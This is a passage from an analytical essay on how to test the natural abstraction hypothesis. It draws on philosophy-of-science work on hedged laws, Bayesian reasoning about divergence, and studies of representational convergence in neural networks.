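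The claim that efficient and correct reasoning has to use natural abstractions can also be tested, as long as researchers measure efficiency and accuracy before they look for the concept. Otherwise a defender could decide afterwards that any learner without the concept must be inefficient or wrong. The threshold for "efficient" also matters. The defender's examples of inefficient reasoning need exponentially more computation or data, but the lookup table in the pixel game grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. On a board of 100 by 100 pixels, it would have 20,000 entries, which any computer can store. A player with this table reasons correctly and fairly efficiently without the concept of a top half. One commenter answered that the halves belong to the scoring rule and not to the board, so they were never natural abstractions. That may be right, but if defenders decide which concepts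 are natural only after seeing which learners lack them, they have a fifth way to explain away counterexamples.

### Relating goals to concepts

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives a more promising reply from the researcher Alex Altair. Small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while large changes in its abstractions might require exponentially different goals. Researchers could then measure similarity, and the hypothesis would predict how fast concepts diverge as goals diverge. Harwood knew of no work that had tried this.

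The shape of that relationship would matter as much as its steepness. If the two features are uncorrelated, the earlier learner with room for only one number keeps the more variable feature until the weight on the other passes a threshold (4/3 for variances of 4 and 3), then switches entirely. If the features are correlated, it keeps a blend that shifts gradually with the weight. Only the blend satisfies the condition that small changes in goals produce small changes in concepts, but discreteness rules it out. Separate natural abstractions should instead produce long stretches with no change in concepts and occasional jumps.

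If a learner has hundreds of concepts, replacing one of them in a single jump is still a small change overall. Altair's proposal is therefore compatible with discreteness, but testing the proposal doesn't test discreteness. Researchers would need to measure changes in single concepts as well as in the whole set.

Another reply in the thread proposed that when people communicate, their shared environment explains more of their common concepts than their similar goals and perception do. This is also a claim about amounts, and researchers could test it by varying the environment and the learners separately. But "more rather than less" is vague, and the result would depend on how widely they varied each.

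Harwood noticed that when he or she pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, people in these discussions agreed that this was obvious and moved on to another part of the hypothesis. Harwood asked one of them what would be strong evidence against it. The commenter said it would be different AI systems failing to converge in how they represent reality, but added that the hypothesis was true under a restricted set of assumptions and that the question was how restricted. The hypothesis can't be tested this way until those assumptions are specified, because any failure to converge could mean that they didn't hold.

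### Laws that hold "other things being equal"

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem for decades. Economists say that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price rises. Taken literally, this is false, because a natural disaster or widespread ignorance among sellers can prevent it. Economists therefore add "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999) point out in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that if this means "unless something interferes", the law risks meaning only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. The natural abstraction hypothesis faces the same problem, because the hedges that keep it from being false could also make it empty.

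Sometimes a precise condition can replace the hedge. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) give the example of the law that a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the change in temperature. The law fails if someone hammers on the end of the bar or a rigid case encloses it, and the list of such exceptions is endless in everyday language. In the language of physics, the single condition that no external stress acts on the bar's surface rules them all out. Earman and colleagues attribute such hedges to laziness, since anyone who wanted to could replace them.

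The predictive gap could serve the same purpose for concepts. The system with the black-and-white camera can't predict colours, the islander predicts laptops badly, and the tarantula predicts Bulgarian politics badly. A pixel player that ignores the rim can't predict a rival that cares about it. Requiring the learner to predict the relevant observations almost as well as possible therefore covers all four excuses. When a learner meets this requirement, the predictive-gap bound limits how much of a concept it can be missing. The requirement isn't sufficient for everything, since the bound needs an exact mediator and doesn't address discreteness or the work of extracting a concept. But researchers can estimate how well a learner predicts without first finding out which concepts it has.

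When nobody can state such a condition, the hedge needs some other justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes an influential 1995 proposal by Pietroski and Rey. They compare a hedge to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception by citing a factor that is independent of the law. That factor must also explain something else, so that the exception isn't the only evidence for it.

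The black-and-white camera meets this standard because it also explains why the system can't tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. A network's small size meets it if the network also does badly on other tasks that need capacity. But if a missing concept is the only sign that a network was too small, the defender has no independent evidence for that explanation.

The standard is too easy to meet. Earman and Roberts apply it to the law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Many spheres don't, but each one's molecular structure explains why, along with other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. The law therefore passes, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz later proved that hedged laws of this kind are almost empty, because they require little more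 than that every outcome has a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently.

That result is especially troublesome for hypotheses about neural networks, because a network's training data, architecture and random starting weights determine almost everything about it. Consider the silly hypothesis that, other things being equal, learners form the concept "blue on a Tuesday". If a network lacks this concept, its training data explain why, along with much else about the network. This hypothesis would pass Pietroski and Rey's test, so passing the test gives little support to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

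The silly hypothesis gives no reason to think that the environment pushes learners towards the concept. A defender who blames a limit should therefore expect the concept to appear once the limit is gone. For example, replacing the black-and-white camera with a colour one should produce the concept of blue without any instruction about colours, whereas nobody would expect a better camera or a larger network to produce "blue on a Tuesday".

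Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, defends hedged laws by arguing that experts know which exceptions matter even if they can't list them, since no rule can spell out everything a person needs to know to apply it. Earman and Roberts answer that a scientific community could then change what counts as interference, without noticing, whenever the data conflicted with a law. They note that astrologers make a similar appeal to expert knowledge. For natural abstractions, there isn't even a consensus to appeal to. Everyone excuses the black-and-white camera, but people disagree about whether a classifier that mistakes an altered apple for a toaster is a poor learner or a counterexample.

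### Giving "wide variety" a definite meaning

Earman and Roberts do accept one kind of law with exceptions, which they call a "near-law". It has to be approximately true in most of its intended applications, and both "approximately" and "most" need a precise meaning. Their model case is thermodynamics, where statistical mechanics makes "most" precise by providing a way to measure sets of molecular arrangements. A gas could in principle gather in one corner of a box, but the arrangements that would produce this are a negligible share by that measure.

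The natural abstraction hypothesis meets half of this requirement. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem defines "approximately" in bits, at least for learners that fit its assumptions. "A wide variety of cognitive architectures" has no comparable definition, because nobody has a measure over possible learners. If we count every possible computer program equally, most of them learn nothing, and if we count only the AI models that companies have released, most are close relatives of one another. Wentworth's phrase about distributed systems and local selection pressures helps decide which learners belong in the variety, but not how much each should count.

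A more modest kind of claim avoids the problem. Earman and Roberts think that good work in the social sciences usually supports statements about a particular population, such as that two quantities rise together in it once researchers hold certain others fixed. Such a statement has definite content even if no law underlies it. The finding that nine language models acquired skills in similar orders is a claim of this kind. Researchers could extend it one group of learners at a time, and "a wide variety" would then mean the groups they had covered. The drawback is that evidence about nine language models would give little assurance about a very different future AI, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

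Earman and Roberts also see hedged laws as signs of unfinished theories. Scientists have found something that is mostly right under conditions they can't yet state, and they suspect a precise generalisation is close to it. This is a fair description of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and on this view its hedges are acceptable as long as researchers are trying to replace them.

### Rescues that predict new facts

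In the nineteenth century, Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers protected the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Later they explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by supposing that there was another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity without it.

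The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists may protect a theory from awkward results if their changes to it predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. Both planets were new predictions, but only Neptune was found. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" if its changes only accommodate known facts.

*An Ontology of Representations*, a critique of several convergence hypotheses, considers the defense that networks develop different high-level concepts because their training data are too narrow. This defense has the merit of being testable, since it predicts that networks trained on broader data will agree more. The odd-one-out experiments gave it partial support, since large and varied image collections helped after reweighting, but still larger ones brought no further gain.

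The defender in *An Ontology of Representations* expects agreement only in the limit, when a sufficiently capable system has learned from every kind of data. Any actual collection leaves something out, so a defender can always attribute disagreement to missing data. A defender could fix this by predicting how much agreement should improve with each increase in variety. The critique also raises a problem for favourable results. People chose what to photograph, scan and measure, using instruments they designed, so even the broadest collection shows the world as people have recorded it. Two networks may agree because they share that record, and more data of the same kind won't rule this out.

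*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* openly accepts the condition of similar pressures and environments, and uses it to make some predictions. Aliens who live under the same physics should have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causal structure and approximate objects. If they also live at a similar scale and do similar things, they should have concepts such as liquids, containers, tools and markets. Only aliens who studied the Earth or learned from human data should have concepts such as apples, chairs, money and promises. These predictions say more than a general requirement of similarity because they match particular concepts to particular conditions, and any of the matches could be wrong. However, the essay doesn't derive the matches from a theory, so if a prediction failed, its defenders might just move the concept to another group.

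Fewer hedges are available when people are compared with one another. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted the strong form of the hypothesis because languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. Differences in senses or physical limits can't explain much of this, so a defender has to appeal to differences in environment and goals. If that explanation is right, people should pick up one another's concepts when they move or change jobs, and they often do. But an AI that shared people's concepts only after a deliberate effort to learn them would be less reassuring than one that started with them.

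### Failing to learn a concept and failing to show it

The excuse that a learner was "too limited" can mean several things. Cognitive scientists separate competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they show. A person may know the grammar of a long sentence but lose track of it because of limited memory. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect this distinction. Because of some superficial constraint, a machine may fail a test that people pass, or people may fail one that a machine passes.

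Firestone recommends making the constraints more equal before drawing conclusions. Researchers can limit machines the way people are limited, limit people the way machines are limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one line of work Firestone discusses, people looked at strange images that had fooled image classifiers. When they had to choose among labels the machine could have given, they picked the machine's answer more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines had come from letting people say that a picture was meaningless while forcing the machine to name an object.

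The distinction matters for natural abstractions because a performance limit and a learning limit protect different claims. If a learner has a concept but can't show it, the two learners agree after all. If it never learned the concept, they do differ, and only the subset claim excuses the difference. A defender who doesn't say which of these happened can switch between them. Each version of "too limited" also implies that a different change should make the concept appear:

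| What the defender blames | Change that should reveal or produce the concept |
|---|---|
| An unfair test | A better test, with no further training |
| Too little data | More examples, with the network's size unchanged |
| Too small a network | A larger network trained on the same data |
| Too little time to compute | More computing time for the same trained network |
| No use for the concept | A task that rewards it, with the network's size unchanged |

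These changes can interact, since a larger network may also need more data before it improves. But if a researcher makes the change that a defender named and the concept still doesn't appear, the defender needs new evidence before turning to another explanation in the table.

The image model that placed lizards near plants is a case where the evidence rules out some versions of the explanation but not others. Fine-tuning the same network improved the grouping, so its size wasn't the problem. Researchers had to train the model further to get that improvement, so a better test wasn't enough either. The model may have had too few suitable examples, or the category "animal" may not have been useful enough in its original training. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the human judgements that supplied the new examples also rewarded the model for using the category.

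## When should a divergence count as evidence against the hypothesis?

A difference between two learners counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis to the extent that it was less likely under the hypothesis than under a rival. The obvious rival is that learners' concepts depend mainly on their own goals, design and history. We can use Bayes' rule to update the odds of the hypothesis against this rival, multiplying them by the probability of the observed difference under the hypothesis and dividing by its probability under the rival. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has derived such figures from the hypothesis.

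Suppose a small model and a large one have different concepts. This is quite likely under the hypothesis, because the small model may have learned only some of the natural abstractions. If the hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.9, a 50% credence in the hypothesis falls only to 47%. Now suppose two models have different concepts although they predict the same observations equally well. If the hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.1 and the rival gives it 0.6, the odds on the hypothesis fall to a sixth of what they were, and a 50% credence falls to 14%.

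In most real cases, nobody is sure whether the learner was too limited. If q is the probability that it was, the divergence has probability 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) under the hypothesis and 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) under the rival.

| Chance that the learner was too limited | Probability under the hypothesis | Probability under the rival | Odds on the hypothesis fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
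| 50% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.63 | 3.7 |

So a good deal depends on q, and researchers have to estimate it from something other than the missing concept.

Hedging a hypothesis weakens the evidence from agreement as well as from disagreement. Suppose the hypothesis gives two learners a 0.9 probability of agreeing, and the rival gives them 0.3. Agreement then triples the odds on the hypothesis, and disagreement cuts them sevenfold. If defenders add enough hedges to lower the 0.9 to 0.5, disagreement divides the odds by only 1.4, but agreement multiplies them by only 1.7. Five independent agreements would multiply the odds by 243 for the bold version and about 13 for the hedged one, though real agreements are rarely independent, since many models train on the same web pages. Defenders therefore can't fairly use the hedged version when learners differ and the bold one when they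 agree.

### Is the concept really missing?

Before explaining why a network lacks a concept, researchers need to show that it does. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from the network's internal activity. A probe can miss a concept that is in another layer or in a more complicated form. It can also detect information that the network hardly uses. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang trained probes on one language model's activity to predict whether its answers would be right, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

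A stricter method is to change the part of the activity that seems to represent the concept and see whether the output changes accordingly. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used a version of this called distributed alignment search in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Another option is model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the combination works, the second network can use what the first computed.

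Once a concept does seem to be missing, five checks help to decide whether limited capacity is the reason.

### Measuring capacity separately

The most direct check is to measure the network's capacity without reference to the concept. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which a model can predict only by storing them because they contain no patterns. They calculated how much a model had stored by taking the entropy of the data and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode it with the trained model's help. As the data set grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter for models using 16-bit numbers.

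Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for a divergence if the training data need far more bits than the network can store, but not if the network could store the whole data set several times over. However, modern language models are always trained on far more data than they can store, so this test would allow limited capacity to excuse a divergence on any concept. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues give the example of such a model trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

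A more useful test is whether the network learned the highest-ranked features. Huang and colleagues studied a simple network that learns many tasks at once, and proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the largest product of task frequency and variance. This is the rule from the three-feature example, with frequency as the weight. If a network has learned a rare feature that explains little variance but not a common one that explains more, limited capacity is a poor explanation for the missing feature.

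The figure for bits per parameter is also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for another set of transformers. Even models of equal size may differ in capacity. State-space models compress all earlier input into a running summary, whereas transformers can access earlier words directly. On one task in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), a state-space model needs exponentially greater width than a transformer to reduce its errors at the same rate.

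### Comparing predictions where the concept matters

Researchers can also ask whether the learner without the concept predicts worse, and by how much. Wentworth and Lorell require the two learners to agree only about the observations under study, so the learners may disagree about the rest of the world. Researchers should choose those observations before looking inside either network.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the colour of a bicycle, which shows in many small patches of a photograph. Suppose there are eight equally common colours, and two networks have to predict one patch of the frame from another. A network that ignores colour should do worse by up to 3 bits, the entropy of the colour. If one network does about 3 bits worse than the other on bicycle frames and no worse elsewhere, it has probably failed to learn something that the other learned. If it does only 0.2 bits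 worse and each patch reveals the colour clearly, the predictive-gap bound implies that its internal state contains most of the information about colour. Limited storage then can't explain why researchers didn't find that information, although limited computation might have left it in a form that is hard to use.

Two learners whose predictions match on ordinary data can still differ when someone changes the data. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations that match on everything observed but give different predictions about the effects of interventions. A researcher could repaint half of the bicycle and compare the learners' predictions again. But if a gap appears, the learners are no longer equally good predictors, and the defender can return to the capacity explanation. Whether that is fair depends on whether repainted bicycles belong to the environment both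 learners were supposed to be modelling, which researchers also need to settle in advance.

### Adding size, data or training

If a learner lacks a concept only because it was too limited, removing the limit should produce the concept. Huang and colleagues tested this on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two artificial tasks to the ordinary training text, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. In one task, the model saw two of 100 arbitrary tokens and had to say which came first in a hidden order. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. The hidden order appeared as a direction in the models' internal activity, and it was clearer in larger models and in models that had seen more examples.

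An ordering of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter even the smallest model could store about 14 million bits, so the small models had not simply run out of storage. Huang and colleagues propose that the tasks competed during training. A small network briefly learned a rare task, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote the same parameters. A larger network had already learned the common tasks well enough that they caused only small updates, so it retained what it had learned about the rare task until the next example. Limited size was therefore still the cause, though measuring storage alone would not have revealed it.

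Such a result supports the capacity explanation but gives the hypothesis little support, because the rival also allows large models to learn more. The hypothesis would gain stronger support if separately trained large models acquired the same concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in two networks that started from different random weights. With the data and training recipe fixed, the number of shared neurons grew as about the 0.68th power of model size, so doubling the size gave about 1.6 times as many. Longer training at a fixed size had no comparable effect.

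Architecture can also matter less as training data increase. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares how well image networks match activity in the visual cortex. A network modelled on the brain matched it much better than vision transformers did when training images were few, but the gap narrowed as images were added, and transformers could overtake it.

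A divergence counts against the capacity explanation when larger models show it about as much as smaller ones. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 published models, with 1 billion to 76 billion parameters, on conservation (for example, that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change its amount). Size explained 2% of the variation in their scores, compared with 24% on control tasks where the quantity did change. But the models differed in many ways besides size, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

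A controlled comparison of network sizes can mislead if the training settings suit only one size. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which used the same settings throughout, networks of width 64 almost never learned to reason by analogy, those of width 128 and 256 often did, and those of width 512 had more difficulty. Someone who compared only 256 with 512 might conclude that capacity was irrelevant, so researchers need to tune the settings for each size before treating a failure to learn as strong evidence about capacity.

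### Learning from a few examples

The hypothesis also predicts that general-purpose learners should pick up a natural abstraction quickly once they encounter it. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, so five labels can single out at most one of 32 equally likely concepts. Like a baby learning words, a learner that succeeds after five labels must already have ruled out nearly every other concept.

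To test whether a learner lacks a concept only because it has seen too few examples, researchers can count how many it needs to learn that concept, such as "blue", and an arbitrary control, such as "blue on a Tuesday". If it needs five for "blue" and hundreds for the control, it probably just lacked exposure. If "blue" takes as many as the control, something other than lack of exposure explains why the concept was missing, at least for that learner. Failure in a small, specialised network would be little evidence against the hypothesis, because the learnability claim doesn't cover such networks.

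Quick success is harder to interpret. The learner may already have had the concept without using it, in which case there was never a missing concept to explain. If people supplied the labels, success shows that the learner can hold a human concept, but not that it would have found the concept by itself. Timing also affects the result. When Huang and colleagues gave networks the same total number of examples in bursts, longer gaps between the bursts led to worse learning. Researchers should therefore test a network straight after the examples and again later, to distinguish a failure to learn from a failure to retain.

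### Missing items or a sliding scale

The last check is whether a limited learner lacks whole concepts or has slightly different versions of them. A continuous range of versions would count against the claim that concepts are discrete.

Sparse autoencoders can help test whether concepts are discrete. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches dictionary entries between the two kinds of network by whether they are active on the same text. If concepts are discrete, most entries should have either a very good match or none. Many partial matches would suggest that concepts vary continuously. Researchers could then train a series of networks with gradually changing goals and see whether individual concepts change abruptly or gradually.

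Using an autoencoder complicates this because it always produces separate entries, even from a continuous range, so researchers should first try it on artificial data where they know the answer. Some differences also take neither form. The same paper proposes that certain features act as "state resets", which the state-space model needs because it can't access earlier text directly. If so, a limit can add a concept that a less limited learner doesn't need.

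Overall similarity scores can't replace this check. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 models arrange sentences. The correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. The score would be low whether the models lack different fine distinctions or all draw them in slightly different places. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for state-space models and transformers, which agreed closely within a single semantic relation but poorly over general text. The two results needn't conflict, because "local" means nearby sentences in one study and a single kind of relation in the other.

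### An imagined case: the tide

Two hypothetical networks are trained on film from a harbour camera to predict the right half of each picture from the left. The large one has a feature for the height of the tide, and changing that feature moves the waterline in its predictions. Nobody can find such a feature in the small one. The tide shows in both halves, in the wet line on the wall and the height of the boats. If we divide the tide's height into four equally common levels, it has an entropy of 2 bits.

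The small network recognises a ferry that calls once a week but doesn't represent the tide, which affects every picture. Limited capacity could still explain this, because the ferry always looks much the same, while the tide changes hundreds of details and so may take many more features to represent. The ranking test is inconclusive until someone measures how much each feature would improve the predictions.

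The networks' predictions are more informative. The small network does worse than the large one by 2.5 bits per picture, and nearly all of this gap occurs around the waterline. The gap exceeds the 2 bits of information in the tide, so under the predictive-gap bound the small network could lack the concept entirely. If the gap had been 0.2 bits, the researchers would have had to look again for the tide in some other form.

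Next they train the small network on four times as much film, and it still doesn't learn the concept of the tide. Networks with twice as many parameters learn it from the original film, whatever their random starting weights. The small network can also learn to sort pictures into high and low water from 16 labelled examples, but does no better than chance on an arbitrary control. The results so far make a good case that the concept is missing because the small network lacks capacity.

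Then the researchers train a dozen more small networks with different proportions of day and night film. None has a feature for the tide, but each has one for the darkness of the lower part of the picture, which combines the tide with the daylight. As the share of night film rises, the balance between tide and daylight in this feature shifts smoothly.

So the missing tide and the feature that replaced it count differently as evidence. If the researchers are now 90% sure that the small network was too limited, the absence of the tide lowers the odds on the hypothesis by a factor of only 1.2. But the replacement feature shows a smooth range of blends, which discreteness rules out. If that range had a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.6 under the rival, the odds fall by a further factor of three. The larger networks represent tide and daylight separately, so this mainly weakens the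 claim that weak learners share some concepts with strong ones.

### Four published differences

*The small OLMo models that missed rare tasks don't count as evidence against the hypothesis.* Huang and colleagues kept the training text the same, and the small models predicted the added tasks worse. The missing feature appeared with either more parameters or more examples. This is one of the clearest published cases of partial learning, although the tasks were artificial and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

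In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the representations of language models grow apart in their later layers. This doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is wrong, because each model may have missed something different. The similarity measure is also hard to interpret. It was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), and highest when both were wrong. A better test would compare particular features instead of whole layers, on problems that both models nearly always solve.

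The comparison between the two networks that draw the same skull is inconclusive for another reason. Capacity can't explain the difference, but training on a single picture doesn't reward a network for representing the width of the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues could settle this by training a network on many pictures from the skull's ancestry, where the width of the mouth varies. If the network predicted all of them well and its features were still fractured, that would count against the hypothesis.

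The group-composition networks that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied count as evidence against the hypothesis, within limits. They learned different representations even though their goals, data and size were the same, so the usual explanations for divergence don't apply. This weakens the expectation that similar learners in the same environment will end up with the same concepts, but not the claim that concepts are discrete. The evidence is also limited because the task was abstract algebra, and interchangeable concepts may be less common in the physical world.

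### One concept or the whole hypothesis?

When a difference survives all five checks, the hypothesis may be wrong, or that concept may never have been a natural abstraction. For example, if a capable AI predicted everything about furniture as well as people do but had no concept of a chair, "chair" might be a human convention. Defenders of the hypothesis can say this about any single concept, so the evidence against the general claim has to come from how often they need to say it.

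Suppose researchers list 20 ordinary human concepts in advance and test each on a capable learner, and that the hypothesis gives each concept a 10% chance of being absent while the rival gives it 50%. Each absence then divides the odds on the hypothesis by 5, and each shared concept multiplies them by 1.8. With two absences out of 20, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,600. With five they still double, but with six they fall by a factor of four, and with ten by a factor of about 27,000. These figures treat the concepts as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence, but they show why the hypothesis can survive one missing concept but not many.

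The calculation works only if the list stays fixed. If defenders of the hypothesis remove items like "chair" whenever the learner fails to show them, only successes will remain, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Nobody has yet committed to a figure like 10%, and without one, six absences out of 20 could count as a refutation or as a minor exception.

Divergence should count for more when it involves a concept that a theory picks out than when it involves one that people happen to use. Temperature nearly satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent, but nobody has shown that "chair" does. A model that predicted gases accurately with no usable version of temperature would be a more serious problem than a model that lacked the concept of a chair. It would mean either that real learners and real gases don't meet the theorem's conditions closely enough, or that a learner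 can contain all the information about temperature without ever putting it in a form it can use. Either would undermine the use of the theorem to explain why learners share concepts, although no experiment can refute the theorem itself.
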